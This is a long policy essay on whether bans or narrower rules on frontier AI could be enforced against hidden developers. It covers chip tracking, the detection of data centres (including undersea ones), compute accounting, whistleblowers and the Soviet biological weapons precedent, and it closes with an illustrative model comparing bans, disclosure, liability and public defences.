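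A limit that applies to everyone may still protect whichever developer is ahead when it takes effect. If two companies are three months apart and each has to wait 90 days per model, the one behind stays three months behind unless it can improve faster between waits. A legislature could reduce this advantage by applying the rules only to developers near the frontier, as Amodei proposes, and by having someone other than those developers set the thresholds. Newcomers would then face the full rules only when their models were about as capable as the leaders', and by then they would probably also have lawyers to help them comply.

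## Could a ban be enforced against developers who hide?

The rules that Amodei and Altman proposed in November 2026 would apply to known companies. A ban on AI development would also have to reach covert projects, which developers hide from a government or from the other parties to an agreement. That depends on verification, which is how outsiders check that a developer or state is following a rule. Outsiders have a fair chance of finding very large projects, which need equipment that is hard to buy and hard to hide, but little chance of finding small ones unless somebody involved tells them.

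### Counting chips

Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that goes with them. Inspectors could therefore watch production at a handful of factories, and governments could halt it if inspection failed. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex.

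Inspectors would then follow each new chip to a registered data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer this to searching for secret buildings, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. They suggest that inspectors count the chips at each site and install cameras to check that none leave. Future chips could also report their own location by answering signals from servers around the world, since a quick reply means the chip is near the server. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

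A developer could smuggle chips, steal them in transit or use ones it had bought before the agreement began. Old chips are the biggest problem at the start, because millions are already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten take these figures from Epoch AI:

| AI chips | Number |
|---|---|
| Total production worldwide | 20.2 million |
| Known corporate owner | 15.7 million |
| Somewhere in China's hands | 1.1 million |
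| Other owners, including small companies and unknown ones | 3.4 million |

They expect investigators to be able to trace many of the chips in the last two groups, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. The estimate is a judgement about what further work would find, but 4.5 million chips currently have no known corporate owner.

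The limit also assumes that chips with a known owner are not part of a secret project. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI had located only 15 per cent of the total, though it searched only for large sites. A government could secretly take over chips that a company is known to own. The estimate is therefore more useful against a private developer than against a state.

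### Finding the buildings

A million chips in one place would use roughly a gigawatt of electricity, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, so they would be very hard to hide. A covert developer would be more likely to use a smaller cluster. The table measures clusters in H100s, widely used Nvidia chips that can each perform about 10^15 operations a second. The training times assume that the chips run at 40 per cent of that speed.

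| Size in H100s | Power needed | Time to perform 10^25 operations | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–200 MW | 3 days | A very large power supply and cooling plant |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 29 days | Cooling equipment too big for the building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 10 months | Chillers like those at a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 8 years | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning |

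Satellite photographs work well for finding data centres with about 10,000 chips or more. A data centre with 10,000 chips fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres but usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, so a small building with a cooling tower stands out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures, but the country under inspection can refuse to let them in.

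Infrared images show heat, which a data centre can't avoid producing. The standard images from the Landsat-8 satellite have a resolution of 100 metres, so a building for 10,000 chips would fill about a fifth of one pixel. Newer commercial satellites can resolve 3.5 metres. At that resolution, an analyst could see that a building was hot, but would still have to work out whether it was a data centre or a factory.

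Electricity records can help investigators find hidden data centres because a data centre uses nearly the same amount of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts. An investigator could check that many sites, though the records would also turn up cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills. A 0.1-megawatt facility would be lost among millions of ordinary commercial customers in the United States alone. A developer could avoid the records by generating its own power, and a hostile government could refuse to hand them over.

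Two other methods are of limited use for finding hidden sites. Intercepting internet traffic reveals little, because the heavy traffic in a training run stays inside the building. Ground sensors can pick up vibrations from cooling equipment, even underground, but someone has to place them near a site that is already under suspicion.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most facilities with 10,000 or more chips if nobody tried to hide them. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might go undetected if its developer hid it, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Combining satellite images with power records would catch some sites that either method alone would miss, but a developer who built underground and ran its own generators could evade both.

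These conclusions don't account for consumer graphics cards or legal obstacles to inspection. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The public record is incomplete. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI said that its searches can miss obscure sites, and that data centres under 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing power.

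Stricter bans are harder to enforce because smaller facilities can break them. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could reach the lowest limit in about a month but would need nearly 80 years to reach the highest. The strictest proposal would also monitor any group of more than 16 H100s, which is far too few to find by satellite.

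### A data centre under the sea

A developer could hide a large cluster by putting it on the seabed. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) work out what it would take to run 100,000 H100s there. The cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts, which existing undersea cables could easily carry, and seawater would cool it. It might consist of 75 to 100 steel pods spread over 2 to 9 hectares.

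Repairs would be the main problem. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips, interruptions occurred about every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half-hour. Technicians often fix such faults by cleaning or reconnecting a cable, which they can't do inside a sealed pod. Microsoft ran 864 servers underwater off Orkney for two years and less than 1 per cent failed, but it never trained a frontier model on them, and faulty optical connections would still be common. The operator could install many spare parts and connections in advance, but would pay for equipment that mostly sat idle and would still train its model more slowly.

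Once the cluster was running, outsiders would find it hard to detect. Teague and colleagues estimate how much it would warm the sea by dividing its power by the volume of water flowing past each second and the heat needed to warm that water:

Temperature rise = power ÷ (heat capacity × current speed × width × depth)

Releasing 200 megawatts of heat into a current of 0.17 metres a second would warm a layer of water 100 metres wide and 10 metres deep by about 0.3°C, which is within the sea's normal variation. Most coastal currents are faster and would hide the heat better. In nearly still water, the temperature could rise by 0.7 to 2.4°C, so a sheltered bay would be a bad hiding place.

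Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of the transformers from perhaps 5 to 20 kilometres away. A foreign monitor would usually have to place them inside the country's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometres from the coast. It would then have to distinguish the hum from the noise of ships and wind farms.

The builders would be easier to catch. Only about 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables the cluster would need. Monitors can track those ships, and a ship that switched off its transponder would attract attention. Repair vessels would also have to keep returning to the site.

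Teague and colleagues conclude that only a rich state that cared more about secrecy than cost would hide its equipment on the seabed. It would have easier options on land, such as a disused mine with its own generators or a building that looked like an ordinary factory, where technicians could reach the equipment and deliveries would look normal. Inspectors should therefore worry more about industrial estates than about the sea.

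### Inspecting known data centres

A developer might not need a secret building if it could do forbidden work in a known one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one method among several. These images can't show what the chips inside a building are doing, so inspectors would need to go inside.

Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which the operator records everything its chips do and inspectors check that no large block of time is missing. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s. In 30 days they provide 7.2 million chip-hours, and the operator can account for 7 million. At 40 per cent of full speed, the missing 200,000 chip-hours would allow about 3 × 10^23 operations, so the site could not have secretly trained a model with 10^25 operations.

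Inspectors could check the records by rerunning some of the work on computers that both sides trust. They could also limit how quickly groups of chips exchange data with the outside, which would still let a model answer questions but stop the groups from training a large model together. If they were still unsure what the chips were doing, they could cut off the power.

A developer could split a forbidden training run across many sites so that the missing time at each looked harmless. In the example, 35 sites would be enough to reach 10^25. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, think cloud companies could probably detect this splitting, but a state that controlled its cloud companies could tell them not to look.

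Inspectors also need the right to enter a site. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. Inspectors with a similar power over AI could check a factory in a few days, but they would first need a reason to suspect it.

### Informants

People can reveal a project of any size, even one too small for a satellite to find. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale computing. Three use devices built into chips or attached to them, and most of that technology still needs work. The other three, which governments could use now, rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

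Intelligence agencies could look for payments to rent chips or hire AI researchers. Interviewers could ask scientists whether they had done forbidden work and compare their answers, although lie detectors are not reliable enough to establish who is telling the truth. Whistleblowers would need protection and a reason to take the risk. America's financial regulator pays people who report fraud 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar scheme for AI could also offer asylum to informants and their families.

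Developers can make leaks from a covert project less likely by hiring few people, choosing loyal ones and telling each of them as little as possible. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how well whistleblower schemes would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

### What chip monitoring misses

Much AI research takes very little computing power. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the new techniques behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

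Many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, so a covert team might have to test its discoveries on a bigger, more visible cluster. Until then, it could make progress without anyone noticing, and the techniques it found could reduce the size of the cluster it needed.

Chip monitoring also does little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Running one takes relatively few chips, and a ban on new training would not delete those copies. A ban could still prevent the release of more capable models, which is a good reason to have one. But police would need other ways to find people who misuse the models already public.

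### Banning the research

In *Why a research ban?*, part of the online supplement to their book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that governments should ban research into more powerful and efficient AI algorithms. They note that a single 2017 paper described the algorithm that made today's language models practical. If another discovery let people train powerful AI on home computers, governments would need much more intrusive controls, and those would fail sooner.

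Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, or prevent every underground network. But they expect a ban on publishing new algorithms to deter perhaps 99.9 per cent of people and nearly all companies, though they offer no data for that percentage. They would leave the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. Scher, who works at the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, informally estimates that a ban would cut total effort on frontier research to 1–10 per cent of its previous level. He calls this speculative, but if he is right, a good deal more research would continue than Yudkowsky and Soares's figure suggests.

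Even an imperfect ban could help inspectors by slowing the fall in the compute needed for a given capability. If that amount falls 2.8-fold a year, a project that takes 10,000 chips today would take only 1,000 in a little over two years, and satellites would probably miss it. If a ban cut progress to a tenth of its current speed, the same reduction would take about 22 years. But progress might not slow in proportion to the drop in research effort. The researchers who continued might be unusually able and determined, or might have AI systems to do most of the work.

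Scher lists 28 methods that could help enforce such a ban:

| Target | Number of methods | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, search warrants, sting operations | Someone must know or suspect that the project exists |
| Known AI organisations | 12 | Automated code checks, resident auditors, review before publication | Staff could do forbidden work elsewhere |
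| Registered chips | 5 | Checks on training code, data and the text that models produce | Hidden chips escape the checks |
| The spread of knowledge and research-capable AI | 3 | Secure storage of algorithms, limits on AI that can do research | Small ideas leak easily |

He considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising methods against covert projects. For known organisations, he prefers software that scans code for forbidden research and calls in a human only when it finds something. He also recommends checking the code of training runs on large registered clusters for unfamiliar techniques. A covert team that made a discovery on a few hidden chips would then have trouble using it on someone else's large cluster.

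Scher thinks that secret data centres are the hardest problem and that it will get worse if AI systems learn to do research by themselves. A covert project now needs both chips and human experts, of whom there are perhaps only tens of thousands. If it needed only chips, there would be far fewer people to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers.

### Privacy and free inquiry

Unlike tracking chips, which mostly intrudes on companies, enforcing a research ban would intrude on individuals. Inspectors might read researchers' code, monitor their work computers, question them about their ideas and decide what they could publish. Scher warns that governments could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Officials might also misjudge a project, because it is hard to predict what research will lead to.

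Many innocent people would come under suspicion even if the monitoring worked well. Suppose the authorities watch 30,000 researchers and, as Yudkowsky and Soares predict, 0.1 per cent of them, or 30 people, break the ban. If the software flags all 30 but also flags 1 per cent of the others, about 300 innocent researchers will come under suspicion. At the same error rate, watching 20 million software engineers and chip workers would put about 200,000 innocent people under suspicion.

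Some of the methods are much less intrusive. A whistleblower scheme requires no routine surveillance, and an automated check can report a violation without showing an inspector the rest of the code. Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to projects that use thousands of chips for months, and would require several parties to approve any enforcement action. Those limits protect ordinary researchers, but they also exempt the small experiments that a research ban is meant to stop. A government can't reliably find those experiments without watching many people who have done nothing wrong.

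Extinction is worse than a loss of privacy, as supporters of a research ban would point out, but this justifies the surveillance only if the surveillance substantially reduces the risk. A state that runs its own covert project can exempt its scientists from any monitoring at home, so the loss of privacy would fall mainly on researchers in countries that obey the agreement.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

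The most discouraging precedent is the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. In 1972, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but, as *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases* notes, did not allow inspections. At about the same time, Soviet leaders began a new programme that used genetic engineering to make more effective weapons. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) places the decision to start it between 1969 and 1971.

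In 1973 and 1974 the Soviet Union created an organisation, later called Biopreparat, that appeared to do civilian biotechnology. According to Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, it had 52 sites and at its height probably employed at least 50,000 people, while military laboratories employed another 15,000 or so. Civilian work never made up much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any site. The programme could produce hundreds of tons of agents such as plague, anthrax and smallpox. Davis writes that Soviet leaders did not believe the United States had given up its own biological weapons, as it had announced in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention gave them no way to check.

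A warning came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that Soviet medical experts took nine years to share information about the outbreak with the United States, and that Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident only after thirteen years. Western governments had cut their budgets for this kind of intelligence, and even after the accident, a senior British official called the threat "nebulous".

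The West learned the programme's full scale only when senior scientists defected, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected in 1989, and a British and American team first visited its sites in January 1991. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior deputy director, defected in 1992. Yeltsin publicly admitted the programme that year, 20 years after the Soviet Union had signed the convention. But when Davis wrote in 1999, Western experts still had not been able to visit the military laboratories. Russian officials later claimed again that the work had been defensive, and the official records remain secret.

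The case should lower expectations of whistleblowers. If about 65,000 people worked on the programme for the 15 years before Pasechnik defected, they worked roughly a million person-years before anyone revealed its scale. At that rate, an AI project with 1,000 staff could expect one such defection every thousand years. The comparison is too pessimistic, because many Soviet workers knew little about the wider programme and could not easily leave the country. But even if AI staff were a thousand times as likely to talk, a project of that size would run for a year on average before one of them did.

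### How AI differs

An agreement on AI that tracked chips would have a much better chance of stopping a large new programme than the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had. Making frontier AI chips requires factories that only a few companies know how to build, whereas a state can grow bacteria from a small sample using equipment that also makes vaccines. The agreement would do less about chips that a state already owned.

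AI companies are also more open than Soviet laboratories were. Their employees change jobs, talk to journalists and sign public letters about the risks of their work, so a private company would struggle to keep a large project secret for long. A government project with security clearances and travel restrictions would be closer to the Soviet case.

The Soviet Union hid most of its biological weapons work behind civilian activity rather than in secret buildings. The equivalent for AI would be a registered data centre that served ordinary customers while secretly training a forbidden model. Satellites would not expose that, but inspectors with access to the chips and their records might. An AI agreement without inspections would have the same main weakness as the Biological Weapons Convention.

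Outsiders would also have much less time to discover a hidden AI project. The Soviet programme ran for about 15 years before the first major defection, and luckily nobody used its weapons in a war. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could train a model with 10^25 operations in a month. If the model was dangerous, its developer might lose control of it or use it before a whistleblower reported it.

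## When is a ban, a narrower rule or no rule the best choice?

Small covert AI projects are so hard to find that some developers would escape almost any rule. A rule could still make the public safer, depending on how much it reduces the danger posed by the developers it reaches and how everyone else responds.

### A rule that misses some developers

The following model is only an illustration with invented numbers. Let V be the danger from developers the regulator can see and H the danger from hidden ones. One unit might be a billion dollars of expected damage a year. A rule removes a share r of V, but some of that work doesn't stop. A share d of V moves into hiding, where it is m times as dangerous, perhaps because no outsider tests it any more. The developers who were already hidden also gain ground on their restricted rivals, which raises H by a share g. Danger falls when:

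rV > dmV + gH

Suppose the rule removes half of the visible danger (r = 0.5) and a tenth of it moves into hiding (d = 0.1), where it doubles (m = 2). Hidden rivals also become 10% more dangerous (g = 0.1).

| | Danger mostly visible | Danger mostly hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible danger, V** | 6 | 2 |
| **Hidden danger, H** | 4 | 8 |
| **Removed by the rule, rV** | −3 | −1 |
| **Added by displacement, dmV** | +1.2 | +0.4 |
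| **Added by rivals' gains, gH** | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| **Total, starting from 10** | 8.6 | 10.2 |

With these shares, the rule helps if visible developers account for more than a quarter of the danger. If hidden rivals gained nothing from the rule, g would be zero and the rule would reduce danger however large H was. But even if nobody were hiding at the start, displacement alone could make the rule harmful if the displaced work became more than five times as dangerous.

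A regulator usually won't know how large H is, but can average over the possibilities. If the two cases in the table are equally likely, the rule lowers danger by 0.6 on average. Doing nothing is safer only if the regulator is more than 87.5 per cent sure that the danger is mostly hidden. So not knowing how many systems are hidden is a weaker argument against a rule than it first appears, though the regulator would also be guessing at d, m and g.

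### Adding detection

Suppose the authorities find and stop 10 per cent of all hidden danger, including the work the rule drove into hiding. In the mostly hidden case, total danger falls from 10.2 to about 9.3, so the rule and the detection together make the public safer. Stopping just over 2 per cent would be enough to break even.

Detection accounts for most of the improvement, however. If the authorities found the same 10 per cent but left visible developers alone, danger would fall to 9.2. Restricting visible developers as well would reduce danger further only if the authorities could find more than about 17 per cent of the hidden danger. A government that believes most of the danger is hidden should therefore fund detection before it restricts visible developers. It would still need a law, because the authorities can stop a hidden project only if hiding it is illegal, but a duty to register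 might be enough.

The risk of detection can also deter people. If fear of getting caught cut displacement by more than half, the rule would reduce danger in the mostly hidden case even if the authorities never caught anyone. The estimates for chips and data centres suggest that this fear would be more realistic for someone planning a very large training run than for a team with eight chips.

### How strict should the rule be?

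A narrow rule might remove only 30 per cent of the visible danger but give developers little reason to hide. A ban might remove 90 per cent, but it could drive few or many developers into hiding. The table keeps m at 2 and omits detection.

| Rule | r | d | g | Total if danger is mostly visible | Total if danger is mostly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No rule** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| **Narrow rule** | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
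| **Moderate rule** | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 8.6 | 10.2 |
| **Ban, few hide** | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 9.4 |
| **Ban, many hide** | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 9.0 | 11.0 |

The ban is safest in both cases if few developers hide. If many do, the narrow rule is safer, and the ban is worse than no rule when the danger is mostly hidden.

These totals leave out the benefits that restricted systems would have brought, such as new medicines. A rule is worthwhile only if it reduces danger by more than the value of the benefits lost. When the danger is mostly visible, the ban that few developers evade reduces it by 3.8 and the narrow rule by about 1.5, so the ban is the better choice if the extra benefits it gives up are worth less than about 2.3. When the danger is mostly hidden, the ban reduces it by 0.6 and the narrow rule by 0.4, so fairly small losses could make having no rule the best choice.

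People will disagree about how to weigh extinction against cheaper software, but they can often agree on which number is in dispute. Supporters of a ban tend to think that V is large and d is small, while opponents such as Koonin expect d and g to be large. Other industries provide some evidence about d and g.

### How much restricted work moves?

In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. Research funded from other sources stayed legal. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) compared later citations to the field's early papers with citations to papers on RNA interference, another new area of biology that the policy didn't affect. American research fell 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level, mostly between 2001 and 2003, and then recovered. Scientists at elite universities and those with foreign partners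 led the recovery.

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant loss over the whole decade. Researchers in the United States had contributed to 34 per cent of the 1,847 papers examined, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference. The two studies are compatible if the policy caused a temporary fall that later work made up for. State governments replaced some of the money, providing $250 million in 2007 alone, and the research became concentrated in the states that paid for it. American scientists also worked more with colleagues in countries with permissive rules.

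Rivals also showed some sign of gaining ground. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people described American reluctance as their opportunity. Still, the United States kept a large lead over every other country.

Countries with stricter rules contributed much less to research on embryonic stem cells. Vakili and colleagues identified ten countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, where the law or prevailing norms constrained this research. Typically, the law banned it but allowed work on other stem cells. The ten countries contributed to 28 per cent of papers on other stem cells but only 11 per cent of those on embryonic ones. Different attitudes to embryos may explain part of the gap. Even so, the gap suggests that a ban can suppress research at home for years, while permissive countries do more of it.

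Bitcoin mining is a closer physical comparison with AI, because it also needs specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Miners run computers that compete to earn new coins. China banned the business in June 2021. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), the network's worldwide computing power reached its low point on 27 June and had almost fully recovered by the end of the year. Rauchs, who worked at the centre, reported that the American share of computing power rose from 16.8 to 35.4 per cent between the end of April and the end of August, and Kazakhstan's from 8.2 to 18.1 per cent.

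Some miners hid their operations instead. China's reported share of the world's mining fell to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22 per cent in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that miners could have rebuilt so much capacity in a month. It thinks many had never stopped and had used foreign proxy servers to hide their location. They favoured small, scattered sites and electricity from outside the grid. In January 2022, seven months after the ban, China's share was still about 21 per cent.

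The mining that moved may also have become more harmful, which would make m greater than one. According to Fortune (2022), research by the economist Alex de Vries and colleagues found that the share of renewable energy in Bitcoin mining fell from 42 to 25 per cent and that mining's carbon intensity rose by 17 per cent. China's miners had used a lot of hydroelectric power, and some of the places they went to burned dirtier coal. But The Independent reports that other studies found mining relied less on fossil fuels after the ban.

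Bitcoin miners can split their work into tiny independent pieces, but a frontier training run needs thousands of closely connected chips. The Bitcoin case therefore probably overstates how much frontier training would go underground. It's a better guide to small experiments and to running existing models.

Users can respond to a ban even faster than developers. On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) tracked more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half for two business days and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting round internet blocks rose. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates a much smaller immediate fall of 8.7 per cent, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Programmers also had legal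 substitutes, because GitHub Copilot, Claude and Bard all stayed available (*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, 2024). The block covered one product for a few weeks, so it is weak evidence of where companies would build AI if a rule lasted for years.

There is less evidence about AI companies themselves. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) describes "regulatory flight", organisations choosing not to develop a technology where rules are stricter, but does not measure how common it is. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a survey in which 43 per cent of British technology founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. Founders who consider moving may not do so, and these founders had other reasons to go, such as easier access to investment. The same article cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's lag in technology mainly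 on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and restrictive immigration policies, with digital regulation a smaller factor.

Rivals' gains also depend on the rules they face. China has required security assessments for public generative AI services since 2023, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months. But China dropped a plan for blanket licensing from the final version of those rules, apparently to help its developers. A government estimating g can't assume that foreign rivals face no rules, or that they face rules as strict as its own.

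Some industries hardly move abroad at all. Nobody began building a new nuclear power station in the United States between 1978 and 2013, partly because of regulation and partly because of rising costs and slower growth in demand. Other countries kept building reactors, but mostly used decades-old designs. Innovation often depends on a few places with the right people, suppliers and investors, and destroying one doesn't create another abroad.

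Displacement therefore seems to be largest where the work is easy to move and other places welcome it. If the United States alone banned frontier training, the risk of displacement would be large, since China has both the researchers and the ambition to do the work. The risk would be smaller if both countries joined the ban, because few other places have enough chips, power and experts. The risk would remain high for small-scale research either way.

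### Five ways to reduce the danger

A government can impose a broad ban or a selective rule, start by requiring disclosure, make developers pay for harm afterwards, or protect what AI might be used to attack. Each option depends on someone being able to observe something different.

| Approach | What someone must be able to observe | What happens if the target is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad ban** | Whether anyone is building a system of the banned kind | Harmless work stops while dangerous work continues elsewhere |
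| **Selective rule** | Which systems are dangerous, and whether their developers comply | Users and staff move to equally dangerous systems |
| **Disclosure first** | Whether reports are accurate and complete | Officials study the wrong models and mistake silence for safety |
| **Liability after harm** | Who caused the harm, and how much it cost | Victims go unpaid, and the developer has little reason to change |
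| **Public defences** | Which weaknesses an attacker or an AI system could exploit | Money protects one route while the harm arrives by another |

A broad ban can be easier to police at known sites than a selective rule. If all large training runs are illegal, an inspector who finds one has found a violation, without having to judge how dangerous the model will be. But a mistaken broad ban gives up more benefits than a mistaken narrower rule. A broad ban makes most sense when the danger is severe, hard to reverse and common to nearly every system in the banned class, and when the main developers are visible.

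A narrow rule sacrifices fewer of AI's benefits than a ban, but someone has to pick the right systems. The June 2026 order was easy to enforce against Anthropic but left a rival's comparable system on sale. Selecting by developer, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, would have covered both companies. A narrow rule therefore makes most sense when the danger comes from an identifiable activity, such as giving an agent live hacking tools without isolating it from the internet.

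### Disclosure, registration, licences and audits

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues argue that before choosing a ban, a narrower rule or no rule, governments should ask whether obeying the rule would reduce the harm and whether anyone can obey it. They call a rule that would not reduce the harm even if obeyed a "regulatory mismatch".

Disclosure is the easiest of the four to introduce, because the developer collects the information and officials need little expertise to ask for it. Legislators who disagree about whether to ban something can often agree to require information about it. But a law might require information that nobody has, such as a full explanation of how a model reached an answer or a forecast of every harm a project could cause. Officials must also be able to check the reports. Guha and colleagues cite accounting research that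 found the benefits of new disclosure rules were concentrated in places that had also strengthened enforcement.

Under a registration rule, developers give information to the government instead of the public, and the government may penalise the use of unregistered models. In the policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), Guha and colleagues warn that a developer could stay under a compute threshold by building several smaller models and combining their outputs. Registration still helps with hidden systems because it makes concealment an offence in itself.

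Licensing requires much more of a government. It needs an agency, eligibility criteria and standards for testing models before release, which Guha and colleagues expect to take months or years to create. They also cite research finding that occupational licences can raise prices and reduce employment without necessarily improving quality.

A regulator could use audits to check whether a company's claims are true, but only if the auditors are competent and independent. An auditor hired by the company may approve its claims without properly checking them. Guha and colleagues suggest that private auditors do the work under government supervision, much as an American public board oversees the firms that audit listed companies. The government would then also need to hire fewer experts. In 2022, fewer than 1 per cent of new AI PhDs in the United States went to work for the government.

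Some of these obstacles have shrunk since 2023. Government institutes now test frontier models, and METR has examined several companies' internal models. But there is still no settled standard for passing or failing a model, so compulsory audits are more feasible today for checking facts than as the basis for a licence.

Guha and colleagues recommend starting with reports of adverse events, which drug and cybersecurity agencies already collect. These reports would help a government estimate several numbers in the model. If many incidents came from unregistered systems, H would be larger than officials had thought. If known developers caused nearly all the incidents, a rule on those developers would look better, though regulators are less likely to hear about incidents at hidden developers.

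In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin argue that governments should go further before harm occurs. They say rules for individual uses come too late, because a model's abilities can surprise its own developers and because the difficulty of making AI respect human values affects every use. They would regulate AI as a technology, starting with research and development.

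The two groups disagree mainly about the risk of gathering information before imposing strict rules. Guha and colleagues point to 2010, when a breakthrough in synthetic biology led to fears that amateurs would soon make weapons at home. That didn't happen, so a strict rule would have prevented little. Arbel and colleagues have the better argument for irreversible harms. For most other harms, requiring reports first is less burdensome and gives legislators better evidence for a stricter rule.

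### Liability after harm

Liability doesn't restrict harmless work, and in principle it applies to hidden developers as well as visible ones. But a victim who couldn't trace the damage to its source, as Hugging Face couldn't at first, would have nobody to sue. Even if the victim found the developer, a small one might have no assets to pay damages.

Even large companies can't lose more than they are worth. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 billion. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk, although society would gain from its spending up to $10 billion.

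The incentive from liability disappears in the worst case. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, said that developers stand to gain trillions of dollars if they automate the economy, but would not be held liable if their AI caused human extinction. The expert thought this encouraged them to rush and to spend too little on safety. Company directors have other reasons for caution, since they don't want to die either, but each may think a rival will take the risk anyway.

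A government could require developers to carry insurance. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to inspect the developer and charge more for careless work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) weighs this benefit against moral hazard, the tendency of insured companies to take more risk because someone else will pay. It also considers whether frontier AI companies could pay for the harm they cause and whether the industry has become too big to fail. Companies that expect a government rescue will worry less about bankruptcy. Even without these problems, no insurer could cover a global catastrophe.

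Liability is therefore most useful alongside a rule that acts earlier, which is how Arbel and colleagues would use litigation. A government that relies on liability alone for catastrophes has in effect chosen no rule for them.

### Stronger public defences

Governments can also make AI less harmful by protecting what it might attack. For example, they can pay for repairs to widely used software or require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. These defences work against hidden systems without anyone having to find them. In the model, a defence that prevents a tenth of the damage from every system lowers total danger from 10 to 9, whether most of the danger is visible or hidden. The defence also gives developers no reason to move.

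Guha and colleagues use biological weapons as their main example. Someone who wants to make one needs a laboratory and materials as well as instructions, so they suggest that stricter rules for laboratories may do more than rules for AI models. They also found that Wikipedia offered much the same pointers as chatbots had given students in a widely reported 2023 exercise. That comparison is out of date, because today's models are far more capable. The argument about laboratories has held up better, and even Arbel and colleagues, who favour regulating AI itself, agree that getting the instructions isn't the hardest part of making such a weapon.

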